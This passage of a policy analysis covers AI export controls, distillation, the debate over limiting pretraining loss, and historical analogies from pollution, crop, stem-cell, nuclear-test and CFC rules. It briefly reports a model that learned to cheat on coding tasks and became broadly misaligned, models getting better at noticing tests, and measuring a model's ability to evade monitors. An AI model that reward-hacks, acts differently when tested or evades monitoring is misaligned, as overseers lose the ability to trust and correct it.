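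If the official is right, the case that scarcity made Chinese developers efficient is weaker. Distillation can look like efficiency, because the total computing power given for training a student model leaves out what was used to train its teacher. Outsiders have difficulty telling the two apart. In V3's case, for example, DeepSeek openly says that it distilled the model's reasoning ability, but from its own R1.

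American developers have tried to stop the practice by watching for suspicious customers and limiting what they can learn from an answer. This is more practical than searching a student model's training run for evidence, because the teacher's owner keeps records of every request. Whether it works depends on how much text the student needs. A developer who wants a trillion tokens of training data and has 1,000 false accounts must request a billion tokens from each, which is easy to notice. But some of the distilled models mentioned earlier needed as few as 1,000 examples. At 10,000 tokens each, that is 10 million tokens, which a single busy programmer could use.

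The Business Times reports signs that safeguards against distillation are working. The Chinese company Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters, in November 2026. According to one unnamed person, the release was delayed partly because these safeguards have become more effective, and the new chip rule could push it into 2027. Z.AI released GLM-5.4 instead, with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets it match models three or four times as large. If so, this is another case of a developer making do with a smaller model when it cannot get the resources it wants.

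*US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, rents its computing power and prefers foreign providers. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, but The Business Times' sources say it expects that to become a year or more if it loses all access to foreign computing power. Moonshot has a reason to complain about the controls, but its forecast is a rare estimate of how much one gap in them helped a developer. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* adds that the government and American developers were closing off several tactics at once, so a company that lost one could not simply rely more on another.

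### How far behind are Chinese models?

In early 2026, Epoch AI put the best Chinese models four months behind the best American ones, compared with an average of seven months in recent years, according to an article on the website of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange. The minutes of DeepSeek's investor meeting, from the middle of the year, put the lag at 12 to 18 months. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* of a gap of up to nine months. Chinese models seem to be between four months and a little over a year behind, depending on which abilities one compares and whether one counts unreleased American models.

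A gap measured in months also depends on how fast the leaders are improving. If the best score on a test rises by 12 points a year, a developer 6 points behind is six months behind. If the best score rises by 24 points a year, the same 6 points amount to three months. A shrinking lag can therefore mean that Chinese developers are catching up, or that the leaders have sped up and the difference in ability has stayed the same.

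The figures in DeepSeek's minutes allow a rough check on how efficient the company is. The minutes say that DeepSeek achieved comparable results with about a twentieth of the leaders' computing power. Suppose the leaders' training compute grows fourfold a year and better methods make each operation three times as productive, the rates used earlier. Their effective compute then grows twelvefold a year. A developer with a twentieth of their computing power and equally good methods would be where they were

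log 20 / log 12 ≈ 1.2 years ago,

or a little over 14 months. This is within the range that DeepSeek gives for its own lag. If the minutes are accurate, DeepSeek has roughly caught up with the leaders' methods since Liang estimated a fourfold disadvantage in 2024, but it does not need to be more efficient than they are to explain its results. The growth rates are old, though, and the minutes do not define "computing power", so an advantage of two or three times could easily be hidden in the error.

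None of these estimates measures what the controls achieved, because that depends on how large the gap would have been without them. People on both sides tend to assume the answer. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* finds little current or historical evidence that export controls preserve a performance gap for long. But a lag that fell from seven months to four might have disappeared if Chinese companies had been able to buy H100s freely, or stayed at seven if no shortage had pushed them to economise.

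How far China's best model lags is also a poor measure of how much AI the country can run. According to the minutes, DeepSeek has the equivalent of about 20,000 H-series Nvidia chips, most of which arrived within two months of the meeting. The largest American models use roughly 800 billion parameters per token, compared with tens of billions for China's best. DeepSeek could not afford to train a model that size with all the money it had raised. A country with few chips can concentrate them on one excellent model and still not have enough to run it for hundreds of millions of people, or to run thousands of agents for research.

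Chinese releases in 2027 will provide better evidence, because the November rule cut off a legal source of chips on a known date. If Moonshot's next major model takes a year, rented American chips had probably helped it a great deal. But it will be hard to tell how much of the delay came from losing the chips, because American developers tightened their defences against distillation in the same months.

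## What do developers do if only pretraining is limited?

Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips used weaker ones, rented better ones abroad and distilled American models. A limit on one training stage would also leave developers other ways to make progress. In late 2026, senior scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic argued in public about which ones they would choose. No such limit is in force, so the evidence comes from how models improved while developers could work on every stage.

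### Pachocki's proposal

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that a modern model's intelligence comes mainly from learning to predict text, and that later methods mostly harness it. He published OpenAI's pretraining loss for every major model since GPT-3.5 and proposed that rival developers use loss as a shared measure. In a passage quoted by Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, he asks them for two things:

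- They should agree on how to test the next generation of models, and how to challenge the safety cases for them, before anyone first uses them.
- They should set common limits, based on loss "and other measurements", and not cross the first one until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to reading models' chains of thought.

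OpenAI employees said online that this was not yet a specific proposal. Pachocki does not say where the first limit should be, but he expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7. OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 at GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when its models began solving open mathematical problems, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

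The calculation behind these numbers is simple. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to the fourth. After doing this for every token in a test text, the tester averages the negative logarithms:

L = −(1/n) Σ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 50% adds 0.69 to the sum and a probability of 10% adds 2.3. Perplexity is e^L. A loss of 0.99 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 37%, and a loss of 0.76 raises that to 47%. At 0.69 it would be 50%.

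OpenAI runs the test on its own internal code, which it keeps out of the training data. According to *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on a discussion with OpenAI staff, they use this code because they know it has never been published, so no model can have memorised it.

### Why loss registers better algorithms

Unlike a loss limit, a compute cap weakens as training methods improve. Suppose a run of 10^26 operations reaches the loss limit today and efficiency triples every year. A developer could reach the same loss with 3.3 × 10^25 operations next year and 1.1 × 10^25 the year after. Under a compute cap of 10^26, both later runs could continue and produce a much better model, while a loss limit would stop all three runs at the same loss.

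Kaplan criticises Pachocki's proposal but still calls loss "a far better metric for model capabilities than total training compute". A limit on loss also applies in the same way whether people or AI agents found the better algorithm, so nobody has to measure how much of the work AI did. Bans on AI-driven research do require that measurement, which makes them hard to draft.

A loss limit is a kind of capability rule because it depends on a test result, but the test comes before the model is finished. Loss falls gradually during a run, and researchers can forecast it from smaller runs, so a developer can stop before crossing the limit. However, measuring loss, unlike counting chip-hours, requires access to the model, so outsiders cannot do it.

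### Kaplan's three objections

Kaplan replied on December 4 with Anthropic's loss curve and three objections. He first objected that loss leaves out much of what makes a model capable. He compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports both the losses and the scores. The last column shows what a limit of 0.89 would have done.

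| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score | Under a limit of 0.89 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 | Allowed |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 | Allowed |
| o3 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 149 | Allowed |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 | Forbidden |

OpenAI used large-scale RL to teach o1 and o3 to reason at length, which raised their scores but left their loss almost unchanged. GPT-4.5 had the best pretraining of the four, so the limit would have blocked it and allowed o3, which is more capable. The effect is smaller among Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly identical losses but score 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". A safety limit needs an upper bound, because a regulator mainly wants to know that the permitted models are not too capable.

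Kaplan's second objection is that developers can easily manipulate the figure. Under a loss limit, a developer wants a bad score, and Kaplan thinks adjusting the training method could produce one at almost no cost without weakening the model, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (凤凰网, 2026). *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z, which would have infinite loss but could be extremely capable.

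A developer could do this less conspicuously. Suppose one token in a thousand contains a Z, and the model gives each of these tokens a probability of 2 × 10^-22, which has a negative logarithm of about 50. These tokens add 50/1,000 = 0.05 to the average loss. A loss that would otherwise be 0.69 becomes 0.74, although the model predicts the other 99.9% of tokens as well as before.

Larsen and colleagues think auditors could catch crude tricks by reading the training code and data, and by briefly retraining the model to bring out abilities the developer had hidden. They are less sure about changes that also have an honest purpose, such as training the model to predict several tokens at once or changing how it splits text into tokens. A developer who used the single update rule described at the start, which can mix pretraining and RL, would also have no separate pretrained model to test. Davidmanheim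 replies that most other measures are probably easier to manipulate than pretraining loss, but he agrees that sabotaging that loss on a known dataset would be trivial.

The third objection is that limiting only pretraining would lead developers to do more RL, which may be more dangerous. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has thousands of RL environments (practice tasks with a way of scoring them) and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. This fits an earlier Anthropic experiment, in which a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks became more widely misaligned. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier*, shares the concern about RL but thinks Kaplan takes his measures of alignment too literally.

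Pachocki worries more about pretraining because he expects a lower loss to make current ways of auditing models less effective and to make models better at noticing when they are being tested. If both men are right, a developer can choose between a model that is harder to monitor and one more likely to have learned bad habits from its training tasks. Nobody has compared the two risks directly, so Kaplan's third objection is more speculative than his first.

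### How far RL can replace pretraining

Toby Ord estimated in Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) that an hour of pretraining gives a model between a thousand and a million times more information than an hour of RL.

A rough calculation shows how the gap can get so large. In pretraining, the model learns from every token. At a loss of 0.9, or 1.3 bits per token, a text of 10,000 tokens contains about 13,000 bits that the model did not already predict. In RL, the model might write 10,000 tokens and learn only whether its answer was right. That result provides at most one bit of information, which it does when the model succeeds half the time. If the model succeeds once in a hundred attempts, each result provides 0.08 bits on average, about 160,000 times less than the text.

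Some of these bits are more useful than others, though. Much of what a model learns from 10,000 tokens of web text is irrelevant to any given task, while a pass or fail result concerns exactly the skill the developer wants. The 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 shows how much a model can gain from so little information.

But RL gives a model no useful signal on a task it never solves, and better pretraining raises the share of tasks it sometimes solves. Raschka says that pretraining gives the model knowledge, post-training lets it access that knowledge, and the software around the model lets it apply it. A limit on pretraining would therefore hold RL back too if governments or companies set it early enough. Larsen and colleagues think it may already be too late. They find it plausible that today's pretrained models are good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher,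 which could then most likely build even smarter systems despite the limit.

Past progress suggests that RL brought a large gain but does not show whether developers could repeat it. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and RL. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. A limit on pretraining imposed after that jump could not stop developers from using what they had learned, but they might not achieve another jump as large.

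In late 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist noted in a running thread, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), that only OpenAI's models began improving faster in 2024. Progress in Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount in late 2025, which might mean that Anthropic started using large-scale RL later. If so, METR attributed too much of Anthropic's acceleration to AI assistance, and each company has had one large acceleration from RL.

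### Ivanov's estimate

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how fast models improve when their pretraining loss stays the same. He used models with public weights because anyone can measure both the loss of the pretrained version and the abilities of the finished one.

1. He collected 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. He left out one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, because it did not fit on his machine.
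2. He measured each pretrained model's loss on web pages, code and other text, all newer than any model's training data, and adjusted for differences in how the models split text into tokens.
3. He fitted the equation

score = a + b × loss + c × release date

to the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. This accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. The coefficient c gives the yearly gain at a fixed loss, and it came to 6.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0.

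4. He compared that with the best open models, whose scores rose by 13.3 points a year in the same period.

The ratio is 6.9/13.3, or 52%, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. If it held under a limit, two years of progress would bring 13.8 points, about what the best open models otherwise gain in one year, instead of 26.6. Ivanov therefore concludes that a limit could at most halve the speed of progress. He adds that such a slowdown might still be worthwhile, or even be the right amount.

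He also warns that the result may not apply to the leading companies' private models, especially if a limit left post-training and longer reasoning as the only ways to improve. The companies in his sample could spend money on both pretraining and post-training. Under a limit, they would spend more on post-training, so progress at a fixed loss might be faster than he found. It might also be slower, because open models can be distilled from stronger private ones. Some of the gain at a fixed loss may have come from teacher models with better pretraining, and a limit on every leading company would eventually end the supply of such teachers.

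### The sudden fall in OpenAI's loss

Kaplan's examples come from years when OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from post-training. A limit on pretraining would have barely slowed the company then, but that had changed by late 2026.

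*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a METR analysis, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. If the faster rate continues, a limit on pretraining would take away far more of OpenAI's progress than Kaplan's examples suggest, and developers would need much larger gains from RL to make up for it.

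Ord suspects that the change is partly an artefact of the measurement, because OpenAI measures loss on code and developers have been training recent models on more code. Ivanov's results are somewhat at odds with this. He found much the same thing whether he measured loss on code or on web text, though he tested other companies' models. Mowshowitz also doubts Ord's explanation, but notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. That could distort the older part of the curve but cannot explain a fall that began in 2026.

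Faster progress in pretraining also means that developers could accumulate more unused improvements while a limit is in force. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports Anthropic's point that developers could spend the waiting time looking for better training methods. If efficiency tripled each year, a company that abandoned the limit after two years could train nine times as efficiently as at the start, even without new chips. Someone who stole the methods could do the same. Larsen and colleagues still think a loss limit would be better than nothing, but they would favour it much more if it also restricted research on pretraining algorithms. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, would rather cap compute, because a limit on which models a company may train does not stop its research.

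### Whose loss?

Two companies can report different losses for equally good models. Anthropic's tokenizer splits text into more pieces than OpenAI's, according to Davidmanheim, and each piece is easier to predict. Suppose two models predict the same file of 10,000 characters equally well, with a total loss of 2,000 over the whole file:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the file | 2,500 | 3,500 |
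| Loss per token | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Loss per character | 0.20 | 0.20 |

A loss limit of 0.69 per token would stop company B but not company A. Measuring loss per character solves this problem, and OpenAI employees replied to Davidmanheim that this adjustment was not hard.

The test data is a bigger problem, because OpenAI and Anthropic each use their own code, and one company's code may be more repetitive than the other's. For now, as Kaplan notes, only the shapes of the two curves can be compared. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily put together one test set for all developers. The third party would have to keep the text secret, since a developer who knew it could train a model to do badly on it. It would also need to run the test on unreleased pretrained models, which developers guard closely.

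### What Anthropic would measure instead

Kaplan wants to keep loss as one measure and add three others, as Faisal and 凤凰网 report:

- the finished model's abilities, on an index such as Epoch's;
- its ability to evade the systems that monitor it;
- how much AI is speeding up AI research.

The index would register gains from RL that loss misses. A developer could also deliberately make a model fail these tests, but Kaplan thinks that would hurt the developer more than worsening the loss. One likely reason is that customers notice when a model gets worse. Customers can't do this for models that a company uses only internally, so Kaplan would have outside auditors work inside the companies and check the figures. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive says the company has begun working with such auditors and calls for legal speed limits to prevent full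 recursive self-improvement.

The tests themselves would be cheap. Measuring the loss of the 100-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples on a billion tokens takes 2 × 10^11 × 10^9 = 2 × 10^20 operations. An A100 running at half speed would take about two weeks, which would cost roughly $700 at $2 an hour. An index with 10,000 questions and 50,000 tokens of reasoning per question would use 500 million tokens and cost $10,000, assuming a price of $20 per million tokens.

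METR's study of the speed of research at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff from August to October. Repeating it every quarter at five companies would take 12 or 13 people working all year. At $400,000 each, they would cost perhaps $5 million, far less than these companies spend on computing power. However, few people have the necessary skills, and the companies would have to show them their most valuable secrets. Pachocki acknowledges that even publishing the loss curve gave competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands.

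Acting on the measurements could delay companies more than making them would. Faisal reports that in late November Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks. Kaplan links his measures to a proposal by Amodei that companies wait a set number of days before using a new frontier-advancing model for AI research. If the new model would make research 1.5 times as fast, a company that waits 30 days ends up 10 days behind where it would have been. Companies will accept that delay more readily if auditors can confirm that their rivals are waiting too.

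## How did rules that prescribed or banned a method reshape other technologies?

No law yet bans a way of training AI models, so nobody has seen how developers respond to such a ban. But governments have told power companies which equipment to install, imposed extra duties on plant breeders who use certain methods, and limited which cells biologists could study with federal money. They have also restricted where armed forces could test nuclear weapons, and banned whole families of chemicals. Prices, science and politics changed along with these laws, so the effects of the laws are hard to isolate.

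### Scrubbers that met the standard and stopped there

Coal contains sulphur, and burning it releases sulphur dioxide, a main cause of acid rain. In 1977, the US Congress required most new coal-burning power plants to install scrubbers, which remove the gas from a plant's exhaust. The scrubbers had to remove 90% of it, or 70% if the plant's emissions were already low. Utilities could also have polluted less by burning low-sulphur coal. Popp (2001) writes in *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990* that Congress wanted to discourage this because miners in states with high-sulphur coal would have lost their jobs.

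In 1990, Congress repealed the scrubber requirement. From 1995, the 263 dirtiest plants needed a permit for each ton of sulphur dioxide they emitted, and most others needed one from 2000. Plants could trade these permits and reduce their emissions in any way they liked.

Tradable permits gave inventors a new reason to improve scrubbers. If a plant's coal would release 100,000 tons of sulphur dioxide a year without a scrubber, raising the removal rate from 90% to 95% prevents another 5,000 tons. The plant gained nothing from this under the 1977 rule, but under the 1990 law it could sell 5,000 permits a year, for about $500,000 at the low price of $100 a ton that permits reached in the 1990s.

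Popp compared patents with the records of 180 scrubbers. These are his results for the plants that each law covered:

| | 1977 rule | 1990 law |
|---|---|---|
| Scrubbers in the sample | 41 | 26 |
| Share that removed exactly 90% | 44% | 12% |
| Share that removed at least 95% | 17% | 73% |
| Estimated gain in removal from one year's patents | 0.02 percentage points | 1.58 percentage points |

Inventors produced more scrubber patents before 1990 than after, but the earlier work focused on lowering operating costs, because the 1977 rule required scrubbers without giving anyone a reason to make them cleaner. The average patent from before 1990 saved a plant about $4,000 a year. A typical year brought about 70 patents, which together saved almost $290,000, or nearly a tenth of what a scrubber cost to run.

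Patents from before 1990 contributed almost nothing to sulphur removal, even when Popp assumed that an invention took 17 years to have its full effect. This is evidence against the explanation that inventors had already found better methods and utilities had no reason to install them. But Popp's sample for the 1990s is small, and scrubbers were no longer the main way to comply. Cheaper railway freight had lowered the price of low-sulphur coal, and more than half of the emissions reduction in 1995 came from changing fuels and other measures.

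Prescriptive rules can also prompt innovation that would not otherwise happen. A paper co-written by Hounshell, of Carnegie Mellon University, found that inventors in Japan, Germany and the United States developed technology to control nitrogen oxides, another pollutant from power stations, only after governments had imposed strict rules. A demanding standard can therefore force engineers to meet it, but they need a further incentive to go beyond it.

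AI differs because regulators have no agreed unit of risk, comparable to a ton of sulphur dioxide, for which they could issue permits.

### Crops with the same mutation and different duties

Plant breeders have long used radiation and chemicals to cause random mutations, keeping the useful plants. Gene editing, usually with a tool called CRISPR, changes DNA at a chosen place. The EU's 2001 law on genetically modified organisms (GMOs) exempted the older methods. In July 2018, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that plants produced by newer, directed methods are GMOs under that law (Gelinsky and Hilbeck, 2018, a commentary defending the decision).

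According to *Regulation of Genome Editing in Plant Biotechnology*, a plant classed as a GMO needs authorisation for field trials and sale, and must be labelled, traced and monitored. Two breeders whose plants carry the same mutation can therefore have very different legal duties if only one plant counts as a GMO. Laboratory tests often cannot show which method produced a small mutation, so inspectors depend on the breeder's records. Inspectors enforcing a ban on an AI training method would likewise depend on the developer's records.

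The ruling changed the legal status of plants already in the ground. On June 5, 2018, Rothamsted Research in England began a field trial of gene-edited camelina, an oilseed crop. *Europe's first and last field trial of gene-edited plants?* (2018) reports that the plants became legally GM within two months. Some EU countries had also allowed trials outside GMO law. Meunier (2026) reports in *Since 2018, the EU has been able to regulate GMOs/NGTs* that these trials either ended or came into compliance.

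The US Department of Agriculture took the opposite approach, announcing in March 2018 that it would not regulate an edited plant differently if traditional breeding could also have produced it, according to a paper by Eriksson and co-authors. The department put similar exemptions into formal rules in 2020, but a federal court struck those rules down in December 2024.

American law had never depended only on the product, however. The department's older rules applied if developers had used an organism that might be a plant pest, such as the bacterium commonly used to carry new genes into plants. The lawn-care company Scotts made a herbicide-tolerant grass by shooting the genes into its cells instead, and in 2011 the department concluded that its rules didn't cover the grass.

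Field trials of gene-edited plants continued in the EU and the UK, taken together, after the European ruling. Scientists quoted in Chemistry World's *Crispr-edited crop research could be crippled by European court ruling* had expected it to set crop biotechnology back by a decade. The best available counts of trials come from Testbiotech, a German group that campaigns for strict regulation. Testbiotech (2024) counted about 40 since 2016, and Testbiotech (2026) put the total at about 100 by March 2026.

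Much of the activity was in Britain, which loosened its own rules in 2023 after leaving the EU. VLOG's *More field trials with plants from New Genetic Engineering in Europe* gives an earlier count of 18 trials in the UK since Brexit and 35 in the whole EU since 2016. The older record of GM crops suggests that EU rules discourage trials. Researchers submitted more than 250 applications in some years of the late 1990s, but now submit very few. Public opposition and poor sales prospects also contributed to the decline.

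The EU has since moved closer to regulating the product. The Parliament and the Council adopted new rules on June 17, 2026. The Parliament's announcement, reprinted in Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*, describes a shift towards judging plants by their final genetic make-up. The rules create two categories:

- Category 1 covers plants with a limited number and type of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. Once authorities have verified this, GMO law no longer applies to them.
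- Category 2 covers plants with more extensive changes, which stay under GMO law.

The method still matters in some cases. At the Parliament's request, edited plants that tolerate herbicides or produce insecticides cannot enter category 1, although European farmers already grow herbicide-tolerant sunflowers that breeders made without gene editing. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2026) add in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* that the reform does not extend to edited farm animals or microorganisms.

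The new rules entered into force on July 16, 2026, but the European Commission says they will apply only from July 17, 2028, ten years after the court ruling that settled the old law's trigger. Until then, edited plants remain under the old law.

A breeder can list the changes in a plant's DNA and compare them with natural mutations, but nobody can tell from an AI model's parameters whether a permitted method could have produced them.

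### Stem-cell research found other money

Embryonic stem cells can develop into any of the body's more than 200 cell types. Researchers first isolated human embryonic stem cells in 1998, by a process that destroys an embryo. A cell line is a population of cells that keeps renewing itself in the laboratory. In August 2001, President George W. Bush allowed federal funding for research on existing embryonic stem cell lines, but not on new ones. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Stem Cell Research*, this limited federal funding to 21 lines. States, companies and private donors could still fund work on any line.

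Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, measured the response to the restriction by counting later papers that cited the field's founding work. They used RNA interference as a control, because it was another branch of biology that took off in 1998 but was not restricted. They then compared American output with output elsewhere.

| Period | US output compared with what the other field predicted |
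|---|---|
| 2001 | 51% lower |
| 2002–2003 | 59% lower |
| 2004–2007 | 29% lower |

By 2007 the difference was no longer statistically significant. The fall began before the August announcement could have had much effect on published papers. Furman and colleagues suspect that uncertainty after the 2000 election had already discouraged scientists, so part of the fall may have come from uncertainty about a future rule.

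The 25 leading American universities recovered almost completely, while other institutions recovered only partly. Harvard, for example, set up a stem-cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. Its researchers had to keep this work physically separate from anything the federal government paid for, and some ran two laboratories. Universities with fewer rich donors could not easily do the same. Papers with both American and foreign authors dropped in 2001 but not afterwards.

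A second study, *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015), concluded that the policy had no significant overall effect. It counted 1,847 papers published by 2010. Americans had contributed to 34% of them, the same share as in RNA interference.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Only 42 papers on human embryonic stem cells appeared in the first five years after the 1998 discovery, according to Vakili and colleagues, so even a steep early drop hardly changes the total through 2010. State funding came too late to explain the start of the recovery, but it helped later. From about 2007, publications rose in the states that had begun funding the research early and fell in those that never did.

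The limit did have some effect on its target. Vakili and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that American scientists did relatively less work on creating new cell lines, though they often did it with foreign partners. The effect was much larger in countries with tighter restrictions, many of which made the research illegal, than in the United States, which only withheld one source of money. Those stricter countries contributed 11% of papers on human embryonic stem cells but 28% of those on other stem cells over the same years.

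A technical substitute for embryonic cells came in 2006, when a team in Kyoto led by Shinya Yamanaka reprogrammed ordinary mouse cells to behave much like them. Researchers did the same with human cells in 2007. President Obama lifted the funding limit in 2009, but NIH (2026), the federal agency for medical research, has paused approval of new embryonic lines while it considers whether reprogrammed and adult cells can replace them. By then it had approved 503 lines, the last in December 2023, and researchers were already submitting fewer. These alternatives may eventually reduce the use of embryos more than the 2001 policy did.

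AI differs because private companies pay for most frontier development, so a condition on public research money would leave them almost untouched.

### Nuclear tests moved underground

In 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which forbids nuclear explosions in the air, in space and under water. The treaty allows underground tests as long as they do not spread radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders.

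The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty left out underground nuclear tests largely because the negotiators could not agree on how to verify a ban on them. An explosion in the air leaves debris that other countries can collect, but seismologists could not reliably distinguish a small underground test from an earthquake. The United States wanted more inspections on Soviet territory than the Soviet Union would accept. The treaty therefore banned only the tests that other countries could detect.

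Public counts differ by a few tests, but the pattern is clear:

| Country | In the air, in space or under water, 1945–1962 | Underground, 1945–1962 | Underground, 1963–1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 215 | 85 | 730 |
| Soviet Union | 219 | 2 | 494 |
| Britain | 21 | 2 | 22 |
| Total | 455 | 89 | 1,246 |

Underground tests rose from 16% of the total to all of it. The three countries also tested more often, averaging about 42 explosions a year after 1962, compared with 30 before. Digging shafts and containing the explosions cost money, but weapons designers could still find out whether a new warhead worked.

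The treaty succeeded as a public health measure. Tests had nearly doubled the amount of radioactive carbon in the northern hemisphere's air by the mid-1960s, and the level has fallen ever since. France and China did not sign, and together they exploded almost 70 more devices in the air, the last in 1980. The treaty did little to slow the development of nuclear weapons, and may even have made a complete ban less urgent, because voters had worried most about fallout.

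Seismometers could detect many of the underground nuclear tests, but outsiders have no comparable way to count the AI training runs that replace a forbidden one.

### Why the ban on CFCs worked

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, once cooled most refrigerators and propelled the contents of many spray cans. In 1974, chemists warned that sunlight breaks CFCs apart high in the atmosphere, releasing chlorine that destroys the ozone that protects living things from ultraviolet light. In 1985, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later, governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol.

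The Protocol lists chemicals by name and gives each a weight for the damage it does to ozone. A country's consumption of a group of chemicals is

Σ (production + imports − exports) × weight,

added up over the chemicals in that group. This let countries cut whichever uses in the group were easiest to replace first. At the start, rich countries only had to halve their use of five CFCs by the late 1990s and stop increasing their use of three halons, which firefighters used.

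Substitutes for CFCs already existed or could be developed. Companies could propel sprays with hydrocarbons or pumps, and electronics factories learned to clean circuit boards with water or to skip the cleaning step. Replacing CFCs in refrigeration was harder. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had set aside most of its research on replacements around 1980 and resumed it when regulation became likely. Large chemical companies could expect to profit from selling the replacements, so they had less reason to resist the ban.

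The treaty also changed as the science and the substitutes improved. Expert panels review both at least every four years. Governments can tighten the schedule for a listed chemical by a vote that binds every member, but adding a new chemical requires an amendment that each country has to ratify. In 1990 governments replaced the 50% cut in CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline up to 1996 for rich countries.

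The Montreal Protocol barred members from buying the listed chemicals from non-members, and later from selling to them, so a country that stayed out would have lost most of its suppliers and customers for them. Poorer countries got extra time to comply and, from 1990, a fund to help them pay for the change. Every country eventually joined.

Countries have phased out about 99% of the listed ozone-depleting chemicals. In 2022, scientists advising the treaty's members expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica. Countries have also curbed at least one serious violation. In 2018, researchers reported that CFC-11 emissions were rising, although countries had declared almost no production. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the authorities there stepped up enforcement.

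The replacements brought a different problem. Producers turned first to HCFCs, which do less damage to ozone, and then to HFCs, which contain no chlorine. These are the Protocol's own figures for three widely used refrigerants:

| Chemical | Ozone damage per kilogram (CFC-11 = 1) | Warming per kilogram over 100 years (carbon dioxide = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| CFC-12 | 1 | 10,900 |
| HCFC-22 | 0.055 | 1,810 |
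| HFC-134a | 0 | 1,430 |

Each step was better than the last on both measures. But 1,430 is still high, and demand for air conditioning was growing fast. A treaty that restricted chemicals only for their effect on ozone gave producers no reason to avoid HFCs. Governments added HFCs to the treaty in 2016 through the Kigali Amendment, which requires most rich countries to cut HFC use by 85% by 2036. The addition was relatively quick because the panels, the reporting system and the fund already existed.

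A CFC has a fixed chemical formula, but engineers can alter an AI training method slightly and argue that it is no longer the one on the list.

### When substitution helps

People covered by these rules generally looked for a substitute if the law left them one. Whether switching helped depended first on whether the easiest substitute still caused the harm lawmakers wanted to prevent.

| Rule | Did the easiest substitute avoid the harm? | Could outsiders check compliance? | Could governments revise the rule quickly? |
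|---|---|---|---|
| US scrubber rule | Low-sulphur coal could have, but the rule discouraged it | Yes, by measuring the exhaust | No, Congress took 13 years |
| EU rule on edited crops | Disputed, because people disagree about the harm | Often only from records | No |
| US stem-cell limit | No, private money could pay for new lines | Yes, through grant accounts | Yes, by presidential order |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | Yes for fallout, no for new weapons | Yes, from debris | No, all three original members must agree |
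| Montreal Protocol | Largely for ozone, much less for the climate | Yes, from reports and air samples | Yes, for chemicals already listed |

Five cases are too few to show how much each condition matters. The Montreal Protocol met all three for ozone and also had trade measures and funding, so nobody can tell whether it would have worked without some of these. The stem-cell limit suggests that easy revision and easy checking are not enough if the substitute defeats the rule's purpose. Motives probably mattered too, since many biologists thought the 2001 limit was wrong and worked hard to get around it, while chemical companies stood to profit from obeying the ban on CFCs.

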